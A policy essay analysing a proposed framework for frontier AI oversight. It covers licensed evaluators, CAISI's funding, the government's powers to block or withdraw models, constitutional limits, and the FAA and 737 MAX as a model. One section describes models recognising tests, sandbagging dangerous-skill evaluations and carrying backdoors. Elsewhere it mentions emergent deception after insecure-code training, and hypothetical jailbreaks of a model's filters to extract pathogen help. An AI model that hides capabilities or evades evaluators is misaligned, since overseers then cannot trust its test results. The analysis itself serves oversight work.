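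Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to find ways around its safeguards. A group of experts would decide which companies got licences. At first they would apply the general principle that a company's work should justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks could not make a model more useful to non-state groups trying to produce known bioterror toxins. The experts would decide what counted as "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art". They would review the licensed companies fairly often in the early years, and add more specific requirements or measurements as they learned.

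The private regulators in this scheme would have more power than the evaluators in Anthropic's framework. With government authorisation, the regulators could impose requirements on developers and collect fines. The evaluators would examine models and publish their views, and any sanctions would come from the government.

The case for a market rests mainly on talent and investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools to govern it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can close this gap by hiring engineers, because public bodies are not set up to take the risks that new technology requires. A guaranteed market would give investors a reason to fund better testing methods and give engineers a reason to leave AI companies to develop them. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so developers would not face a separate system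 in each. Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Some of these advantages are much smaller for frontier AI. Anthropic's financial test would cover few developers, so officials would save little work by supervising the evaluators instead of the developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry of two or three companies would struggle to support competing regulators.

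It would also be hard to tell which evaluators were good. With self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, the government can count accidents and see whether one regulator's customers have too many. It cannot do this with pandemics, because until an attack happens, an evaluator that has missed a dangerous ability has the same record as one that had nothing to find. To tell them apart, the government could plant hidden flaws in test models or repeat some evaluations itself. Either would take skilled staff, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that governments would still need more in-house expertise.

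A government tester has no customers to please. It can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which matters for biology and cyberattacks. It also answers, at least indirectly, to voters, who have a claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. In the framework, Anthropic treats government testing as the ideal and suggests that it could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. But a government tester would depend on Congress for money and on the president for freedom to report its findings.

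### How much capacity exists

CAISI, which changed its name in the second half of 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a government tester. It tests models under voluntary agreements and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic's *Policy* says the company already submits its models to CAISI and to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. Some of the largest developers therefore already accept outside testing, though they are free to stop.

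CAISI is very small for this work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, and the rest came from a temporary federal loan. If CAISI bought no computing power, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees at the $350,000 a year, including overhead, that IFP assumes each one costs. The table compares these figures with what others have proposed.

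| Annual budget for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Funding in fiscal 2026 | $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill, as the House science committee approved it | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited version | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of the eventual need | about $100 million |

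IFP based its estimates on the tasks in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which include work on standards and foreign models. The limited version could run only basic evaluations. Neither estimate allows for reviewing every covered developer's risk reports, which the framework would require a government evaluator to do.

Even the larger sums are small for the industry. If six covered developers shared the $84 million equally, each would pay $14 million, or less than 1.4% of any research budget over $1 billion. Recruitment may be a harder problem than funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wants CAISI to recruit them for limited periods.

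CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders and its independence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that CAISI officials report informally to a White House office. CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

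CAISI may have only partly stopped publishing. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) responded to reports that CAISI had been told to stop releasing its findings on frontier models, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. Yet NIST lists later work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models that came out in June and August. The order may have exempted foreign models, or CAISI may have stopped later. In either case, a tester whose findings on American models stay secret could advise the government but could not do the public part of the evaluator's job. The same applies to the National Security Agency, which has a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The White House finalised the programme's rules in August but had not released them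 by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Britain spends much more for its size on its AI Security Institute. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, more than 50 times CAISI's funding, to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to the institute. The institute's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows what kind of testing a well-funded public body can do. The institute has also run a joint exercise with CAISI.

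The private evaluators include commercial firms and two non-profit research groups, METR and Apollo Research. Hadfield and Clark give the example of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Anthropic hired in 2023 to study whether its models could help people make biological weapons. Deloitte bought Gryphon the following year. Hadfield and Clark expect a licensing system to bring such groups more donations or turn some of them into companies with investors.

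Private and public testers also work together. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks and the first product of its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells training data to AI developers, the sort of business tie that the framework would require an evaluator to disclose. DualChem would not cover any of the framework's four risks, which do not include chemical weapons.

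### What the tests can miss

The tests would have limits even with more staff. How well a model performs depends partly on its scaffolding, the software and tools that let it plan, run code and check its work. A tester with poor scaffolding will underestimate the model, and an attacker may later find a better set-up. IFP points out that evaluators have to experiment with different set-ups and read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. A model may score high because it found a shortcut, or low because the question was faulty. Testing for hidden backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger, is still an open research problem.

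Some models can also recognise a test, and may remark in their reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed, since it may recognise a test without writing that down. This problem most affects tests for loss of control, which often put a model in a staged situation where it could deceive its developer or escape supervision. If the model behaves well because it has noticed the staging, evaluators learn little about what it would do in real use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, although evaluators can make this harder by training it to do its best.

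Evaluators could partly get around this by studying records of how a model behaves in ordinary use, especially inside the company that built it. The framework would let them ask about such records and entitle them to a reasonable response. But the records are not on Anthropic's list of what every evaluator must receive, and a developer could argue that they contain confidential information about its customers or its research.

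## How the government could block or withdraw a model

The Agency would receive the developers' documents and the evaluators' reviews, and could act on what it found in them. Anthropic is more tentative about this power than about the rest of its rules for developers. It recommends eventually having a way to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk, but calls the subject difficult and gives legislators a range of options. They could start with a lighter version and revisit it as models become more capable and evaluators gain experience.

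The Agency would look for any of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four risk areas, even with safeguards in place.

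A developer could commit the procedural violations with a harmless model. Only the last ground concerns danger, and it is ambiguous because Anthropic writes that the risk assessment "and/or" the evaluation must have found the risk. If legislators required both, a developer could protect itself by disagreeing with its evaluator. If either were enough, the Agency could act against a developer that admitted a significant risk in its own report, so candid companies would be more exposed than evasive ones. The ban on false statements would not cover a report that was merely optimistic.

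Anthropic does not define "significant" either. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use a certain model to start a pandemic that would kill a million people. That works out to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, though many people would call a one in 1,000 chance a small risk.

Where it finds a violation, the Agency could seek three remedies:

- fines for deploying models with inadequately mitigated risks
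- a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violations
- in extreme cases, an order to restrict the use of models already deployed, and access to them.

The ban applies to the whole company, not just one model. If Alder, the imaginary established lab, failed to publish a system card, the Agency could hold up all of Alder's upcoming releases. That gives labs a strong incentive to publish the required documents, since a lab with $6 billion in revenue might ignore a fine but not a blocked launch. The ban could also delay a safer replacement for a dangerous model, so a statute would need an exception for releases that correct the violation.

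Anthropic also suggests three safeguards against abuse of these powers:

- **Court enforcement.** The Agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe were imminent, the law could allow provisional remedies that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them, or it could put the lawsuit on a fast track.
- **Limited discretion.** The Agency could act only on the listed violations and never on its own assessment of risk.
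- **Equal treatment and judicial review.** The Agency would hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards. It could not favour or penalise a developer for reasons unrelated to the four risks or the model's evaluation record, and a developer could challenge a remedy through an expedited court process.

The Agency might be able to take a model offline within hours, or it might only be able to ask a judge to act on someone else's report, depending on which of these options legislators chose.

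### A danger the evaluator finds

Suppose Alder releases a model called Heron on 1 February. In its July risk report, Alder rates the biological risk as low. The evaluator publishes its review on 1 August and disagrees. It found that people with basic laboratory training used simple tricks to get past Heron's filters and then solved pathogen-production problems that they had been unable to solve without the model. The evaluator concludes that Heron poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on.

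The table gives one possible sequence of events if the Agency could issue orders itself, and another if it had to sue.

| Date | The Agency can issue orders | The Agency must sue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | It orders Alder to limit Heron to vetted customers and release no new models | It files a lawsuit and asks for a provisional order |
| 5 August | Alder complies and asks a court to review the order | Heron stays on general sale |
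| 25 August | Alder adds stronger filters, and the evaluator starts retesting | The judge decides that the risk is not imminent and refuses the provisional order |
| 15 September | The evaluator finds that the filters work, and the Agency lifts its order | The two sides are exchanging expert reports |
| 1 February | Heron has been back on sale for months, with better filters | The judge rules for the Agency, a year after Heron's release |

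The lawsuit goes badly for the Agency because it has to show that the danger is "imminent". The evaluator has shown what Heron can do, but has not found anyone planning an attack. Alder's lawyers would point out that six months had passed without an attack. The Agency would answer that people preparing a pathogen do not announce it, and a judge with no training in biology would have to decide between the two arguments. Legislators could avoid this dispute by making the capability alone enough for a provisional order.

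How much the delay matters depends on the size of the risk. If Heron creates a one in 1,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills a million people, six more months on sale would cause 500 expected deaths. US regulators commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the expected harm is over $5 billion. Withdrawing Heron completely for those six months would cost Alder $1.5 billion if the model earns half of the company's revenue, so the Agency should act fast. But if the evaluator has overestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the expected harm from the delay is about $500 million, and the withdrawal does more harm than good. Evaluators can't estimate such risks to within a factor of ten, so any design will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

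The direct order has a weakness too, because Anthropic does not specify whether it would stay in force while a court reviewed it. If courts routinely suspended orders during review, the Agency would be little better off than if it had to sue. The provisional remedy seems the best of Anthropic's options for a case like this, because the Agency could act within days but would still have to persuade a judge soon afterwards. Anthropic left the standard of proof open in June, and its later draft bill set a stricter court test.

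### A danger the evaluator misses

Now suppose that Heron is just as dangerous, but the evaluator wrongly finds it safe. The evaluator is qualified, has no ties to Alder, and had two months with full access to the model, but its testers weren't good enough at getting past the filters. Alder has published every document on time. In September, scientists at a national laboratory use classified methods to get the missing steps out of Heron, and they tell the Agency.

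If legislators had limited the Agency's discretion as Anthropic suggests, the Agency could not use any of its blocking powers. There is no violation, the documents are complete, the evaluator was fit for the job, and neither Alder nor the evaluator found a significant risk. The laboratory's result is part of the government's own assessment, which the Agency would not be allowed to act on. Even with authority to issue direct orders, the Agency would have no grounds for one.

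The Agency could show Alder the results and ask for a fix. A responsible company would probably agree, but the government can make that request without a new law. The Agency could also argue that an evaluator who missed something so serious must have been unqualified, though a court might well decide that the Agency was really acting on its own view of the risk. Or it could wait for the next review, which might be months away.

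The limit on discretion is a safeguard that would hinder the Agency much more than court enforcement would. If the Agency had to sue but could use its own evidence, it could take the laboratory's findings to a judge, in closed session if necessary. If it could not use its own evidence, it could not act on those findings even with the power to issue orders.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) insists that the government must always keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail. ARI also wants the government to do the evaluating at first, because a private market will take time to develop.

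Anthropic's framework partly solves this problem, since a government body could take over the evaluator's role. If that body found Heron dangerous, its report would count as an evaluation, and the Agency could act. But if the Agency itself were the evaluator, it would be acting on its own assessment, and the limit on its discretion would have little effect. Congress could put the testers and the enforcers in separate bodies. It could also let the Agency order a second evaluation, from an evaluator chosen at random, if it had evidence that the first had missed something. The decisive judgment would still come from outside the Agency, and the delay might be weeks instead of months.

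An evaluator could also find danger where there is none. The Agency would not have to act on that finding, because the remedies are optional. The safeguards barely limit this discretion. The Agency could punish one company for a bad evaluation and spare a company with friends in the White House whose evaluation was equally bad. The rule on equal treatment forbids that, but Anthropic's proposal gives a right of challenge only to developers that face a remedy. The public would have no way to complain that the Agency spared someone, and American courts seldom review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

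### Approval before release or action after it

Amodei uses aviation as his example. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified the design, but the framework has no equivalent licence for each model. Alder could release Heron without asking anyone, and the Agency would then have to find a violation. The model would stay on the market if a review were late, whereas an approval system would keep it off until the review was finished.

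The framework would let the Agency reverse a release, but its wording gives the Agency little power to block a model before its first release. The finding of danger must concern models "as deployed", and the ban covers "further" models. On a literal reading, the Agency could stop Heron's launch only if Alder had already committed a violation. To change this, legislators would have to let the Agency act on a pre-release review of the model as the developer plans to deploy it.

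*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes full approval, under which a developer would have to demonstrate safety through extensive testing and analysis before it got permission to proceed. The government could require this permission before the developer trains a model, before it publishes the weights, and before it sells access to the model on its own servers. Nuclear regulation works similarly, with one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Anthropic does not propose requiring such permission at any point.

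There are good reasons for the government to act after a model's release rather than before it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours. Ordinary use also reveals problems that testers miss. There are few evaluators, so requiring every model to wait for one could create long queues, including for models that turn out to be harmless.

But some harms can't be reversed. Someone who has obtained a method for making a pathogen still has it after the model goes offline, and in the invented case, Heron was on sale for six months before anyone outside Alder published a warning. The example of Claude Mythos Preview also supports review before release. Anthropic held it back from general release, but a less careful company could have sold the same model to everyone, and nothing in the framework would clearly have stopped the launch. For models well beyond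 anything already on sale, the case for evaluation before release seems much stronger than the case against it.

Even the power to withdraw a model goes further than recent state bills. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required a full shutdown capability. The think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has this requirement. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

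Anthropic does not ask developers to show in advance that they could carry out a withdrawal order. Withdrawing a model would be easy if it ran only on one company's servers, but harder if cloud providers and large customers ran their own copies.

### Models that never leave the company

Blocking a model's release does not stop its developer from using it internally. The dangers of loss of control and automated research may arise before any customer has access to the model.

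The framework only partly covers models that developers use internally. Risk reports would cover some of them. Anthropic also writes of developers "deploying" models internally, so an order to restrict deployed models could plausibly apply to them. Under that reading, if an evaluator found that one of Alder's internal research models might escape supervision, the Agency could order Alder to stop using it. Alder would reply that deployment means offering a model to customers. The statute could settle this with one sentence stating whether deployment includes internal use.

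The six-month reporting schedule is a bigger problem. It leaves the same gap for internal models as for public releases, so Alder could use a powerful new model, perhaps to help train its successor, for more than six months before an evaluator published anything about it. Alder would also be the first to judge whether the model was risky enough to report.

None of the remedies would stop a developer from training a model. A ban on releases might lead Alder to use a blocked model more heavily for its own research, where outsiders would see less of what the model did. Requiring developers to notify the Agency when they begin using a model more capable than any they sell would address much of this problem and place little burden on them.

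### Weights that nobody can recall

Suppose instead that Alder had published Heron's weights on 1 February. By August, thousands of people might have copies. The Agency could order Alder to take down the files and ask hosting sites to do the same, but the copies would remain. People with copies could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Fining Alder or banning its next model might deter other companies, but it would not stop people from using Heron.

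Anthropic treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident. Its framework has no specific provision for a developer that deliberately publishes them, although the public would face much the same danger. For open-weight models, an effective block has to come before release. Legislators could require prior approval for publishing weights without requiring it for other releases. The evaluator should then test the model with its safeguards removed, because an attacker would remove them.

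This would be controversial, since open-weight models are cheap, popular and useful for research. In July 2026, the chip company Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on them. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the company wanted to ban everything that makes such models good.

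Requiring models to pass a test without their safeguards before release might amount to a ban on the most capable ones, though not a general ban. A model that is dangerous without its safeguards could never pass, however good the safeguards were. The test would also miss small developers like Cedar, which the framework exempts.

### Who would hold the power

A government that can block dangerous models can also threaten companies it dislikes. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the company's most capable models. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) covers the dispute over whether the controls were punishment for an earlier quarrel. David Sacks denied that they were. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the administration's approach to AI safety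 haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits.

These complaints partly support the framework, because officials acted without a statute that defined the grounds for doing so. A statute would restrain them if it were written well, but otherwise it would give them another power to abuse.

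For most of the past century, Congress usually protected regulators from the president by making them independent commissions. Their members served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely ended this arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, 19 days after Anthropic published the framework.

The case began in March 2025, when President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him six to three and overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 precedent that had upheld the limit on removing FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts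 reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it for him.

The president could almost certainly dismiss the Agency's leaders at will, however legislators designed it, because even the weakest version would perform an executive function. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court regards three functions as executive: making rules for private parties, deciding cases inside an agency, and suing in the name of the United States. An Agency that could only go to court would still perform the last of these.

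The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld protections for its governors because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. The Court did not decide how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service warns that this reasoning may affect protections for ordinary civil servants, who would include the government's model testers.

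Congress could still require Senate approval for more of the Agency's officials, set procedures the Agency must follow before it acts, or require a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority vote. Such rules protect companies from a hostile president much better than they protect the public from a negligent one. For example, if a five-member commission needed four votes to block a model and the president's party held three seats, the president could not get a rival's model blocked without a vote from the other party. But he could dismiss the two opposition members and leave their seats empty, and then the commission could not block any model.

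The ruling also strengthens the case for Anthropic's other safeguards. The president cannot fire a private evaluator, so if the Agency could act only on an evaluator's finding, a president who wanted to hurt a company would first need an independent evaluator to find something wrong. This protection is weaker if the Agency also licenses, rates and assigns the evaluators. Court enforcement is a stronger protection because federal judges have life tenure.

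On balance, legislators would do better to let the Agency use its own evidence but make it persuade a judge, with short provisional orders for emergencies. That would deal with both versions of the Heron case and with most political abuse. It would not help if the president told the Agency not to sue.

Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, urged the Court to enforce other limits on agencies, including the right to a jury trial and the rule against vague laws, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). In 2024 the Court had already held that the right to a jury trial barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fines for fraud in its own tribunal. An Agency that fined developers directly would invite a similar challenge, and the undefined phrase "significant risk" would invite one for vagueness.

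### Could a block violate freedom of speech?

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. If a language model's output counts as speech, an order blocking the model might be a prior restraint.

Barthold (2026) makes two arguments for the developers' side in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information and judge it for themselves, whatever its source. He also argues, relying on Moody v. NetChoice, a recent Supreme Court case about social media, that AI companies make expressive choices, much as an editor does, when they select training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. If he is right, users as well as developers might be able to sue over a blocked model. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*,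 Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has urged lawyers to work out who outside the labs could bring such cases.

The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view. He argues that speech needs a protected speaker and that an AI model is not one. The First Amendment still applies, but less stringently, when the government regulates tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

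Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, take a middle position. They expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI, as an amplified form of the users' own speech. They think weights probably have no protection, because weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as speech in Bernstein v. Department of State, a 1990s case about encryption software. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also considers the question unsettled and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections even so.

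If the First Amendment does apply, the outcome depends largely on which test a court uses. The strictest test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government lost because it could not show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal judge did block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision. An evaluator's estimate that a model might help someone build a weapon would rarely meet the Pentagon Papers standard.

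Courts are more lenient with licensing schemes, provided these have certain protections. Mark and Scher list four, and the framework has some of them.

| What courts look for | What the framework offers |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for a refusal | A list of violations, but no definition of "significant" risk |
| Prompt decisions | Expedited court review, but no deadline for the Agency to lift a ban |
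| Judicial review | Yes, if legislators adopt that safeguard |
| Burden of proof on the government | Yes if the Agency must sue, unclear if it can issue orders |

The version that requires the Agency to sue is therefore the most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, but it is also the slowest. Adding definitions and deadlines would fix most of the other weaknesses without slowing the Agency down.

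The ban on further models may be the remedy most vulnerable to a legal challenge. In Near v. Minnesota (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that stopped a newspaper from publishing because of what it had already printed. A developer could argue that blocking its next model because of a violation with the last one is the same thing. The Agency could answer that its ban ends once the developer corrects the violation and has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. That answer is good when the violation is a missing evaluation, but weaker when the violation consists of text the model can produce.

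A test for weapons instructions might well count as restricting speech because of its content, and courts usually uphold such restrictions only if they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the test could survive, citing Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court let the government ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Biological weapons fit this precedent well, but Mark and Scher concede that some judges may find loss of control too abstract.

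Critics also argue that mandatory safety tests could accidentally censor speech. Training changes models in ways developers do not fully understand. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Training a model to pass a biology test might similarly change how it discusses politics. Mark and Scher expect better methods to reduce such side effects. Limiting the power to four risks also helps, because the Agency would have no grounds to block a model for its political opinions.

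The duty to publish documents may face its own legal challenge. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. If courts struck down such duties, the Agency could no longer block a model because its developer had failed to publish a report. Congress might still be able to require developers to give the reports to the government in confidence, but the public would not see them.

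## The Federal Aviation Administration as the model

Amodei proposes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the model for an AI regulator, but the FAA relies on measurements and experience that do not yet exist for AI. Its methods also failed on the Boeing 737 MAX, largely because of one piece of new software.

### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A new design needs three kinds of certificate. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the manufacturing, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

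1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA and applies for certificates, and the FAA begins to assess the risks.
2. The FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. It can add special conditions, grant exemptions or accept an unusual feature that is equally safe.
3. The manufacturer drafts certification plans that specify which test, analysis, inspection or simulation will show compliance with each rule. The FAA checks that these methods are sound.
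4. The manufacturer prepares its factory, and the FAA audits it.
5. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in flight. The FAA inspects the prototypes, oversees flight tests and checks the results against the rules.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues the production certificate once the manufacturer has shown that it can build the same aircraft consistently.

The textbook *Airworthiness* explains that a type certificate does not itself allow anyone to operate an aircraft. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with a production certificate can get an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft it builds without proving the design again.

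The FAA estimates that certifying a new aircraft type takes 5 to 9 years. Changing an existing type usually requires an amended certificate, which takes 3 to 5 years. If a danger appears later, the agency can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft or change how it is operated. In an emergency, it can ground every aircraft of that type.

### Where "one in a billion" comes from

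The FAA allows a failure to be more likely if its effects are less severe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of such a failure must be on the order of one in a billion (10^-9) or less per flight hour. For a "hazardous" failure, which might kill a small number of passengers, the limit is about one in ten million (10^-7).

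According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the stricter figure comes from the goal for the whole aircraft, which is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have only a hundredth of that risk, or 10^-9 per hour.

Test flights cannot confirm that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, because showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation is wrong if one fault can disable both sensors, so the FAA also requires that no single failure can cause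 a catastrophe, and it treats a low calculated risk as only part of the evidence.

Complex software has too many possible states to test them all, so the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process, in which engineers write down every requirement and verify that the design meets it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI, reports that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the main standard, DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes fit that record only in a narrow sense, because the lethal flaw was in Boeing's design, and the software responded to false data much as designed.

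### Company employees who check for the FAA

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, who oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Federal law lets the agency delegate some of the checking to employees of the manufacturers, who pay them even though they represent the FAA in this work. The agency has delegated since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more. The FAA denies that this amounts to self-certification and says it stays directly involved in testing new features.

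By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans for the software later implicated in the crashes, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, World of Aviation reported. CAISI's whole 2026 budget would pay for a similar number of technical staff, 43.

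Delegation creates a worse conflict of interest than letting an AI developer hire its own evaluator, because the checker works for the company full time. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and fitted larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate in January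 2012 and received it in March 2017.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, documents what Boeing knew and the FAA did not:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.
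- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail's stabilizer farther at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

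Some of this was within the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that the company and the agency had followed the established process. FAA pilots had also tested MCAS in flight. But an international panel of regulators found that MCAS was not evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents sent to the FAA, according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that the panel also concluded that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

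On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew switched off power to the stabilizer, which allowed them to land safely. The captain logged several warnings but did not mention switching off the power. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

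The FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) recounts that the agency issued an emergency directive on 7 November that added instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The MAX kept flying. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It lifted the order in November 2020, after changes to MCAS and other parts of the aircraft.

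Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the agency a say over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf, and raises the penalties for pressuring them. Another provision led the FAA to ask for clearer documentation of how systems fail and how quickly pilots must respond. The law also created a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel made 53 recommendations in 2024.

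The inspector general still lists 2 of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changed products to address new technology added to old designs, as MCAS was. Anthropic's rule on system cards leaves a similar gap because it doesn't define "materially", and an AI company would have the same reason as Boeing to call something new a small change.

### What aviation offers as a model

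Anthropic's framework borrows less from aviation than Amodei's comparison suggests.

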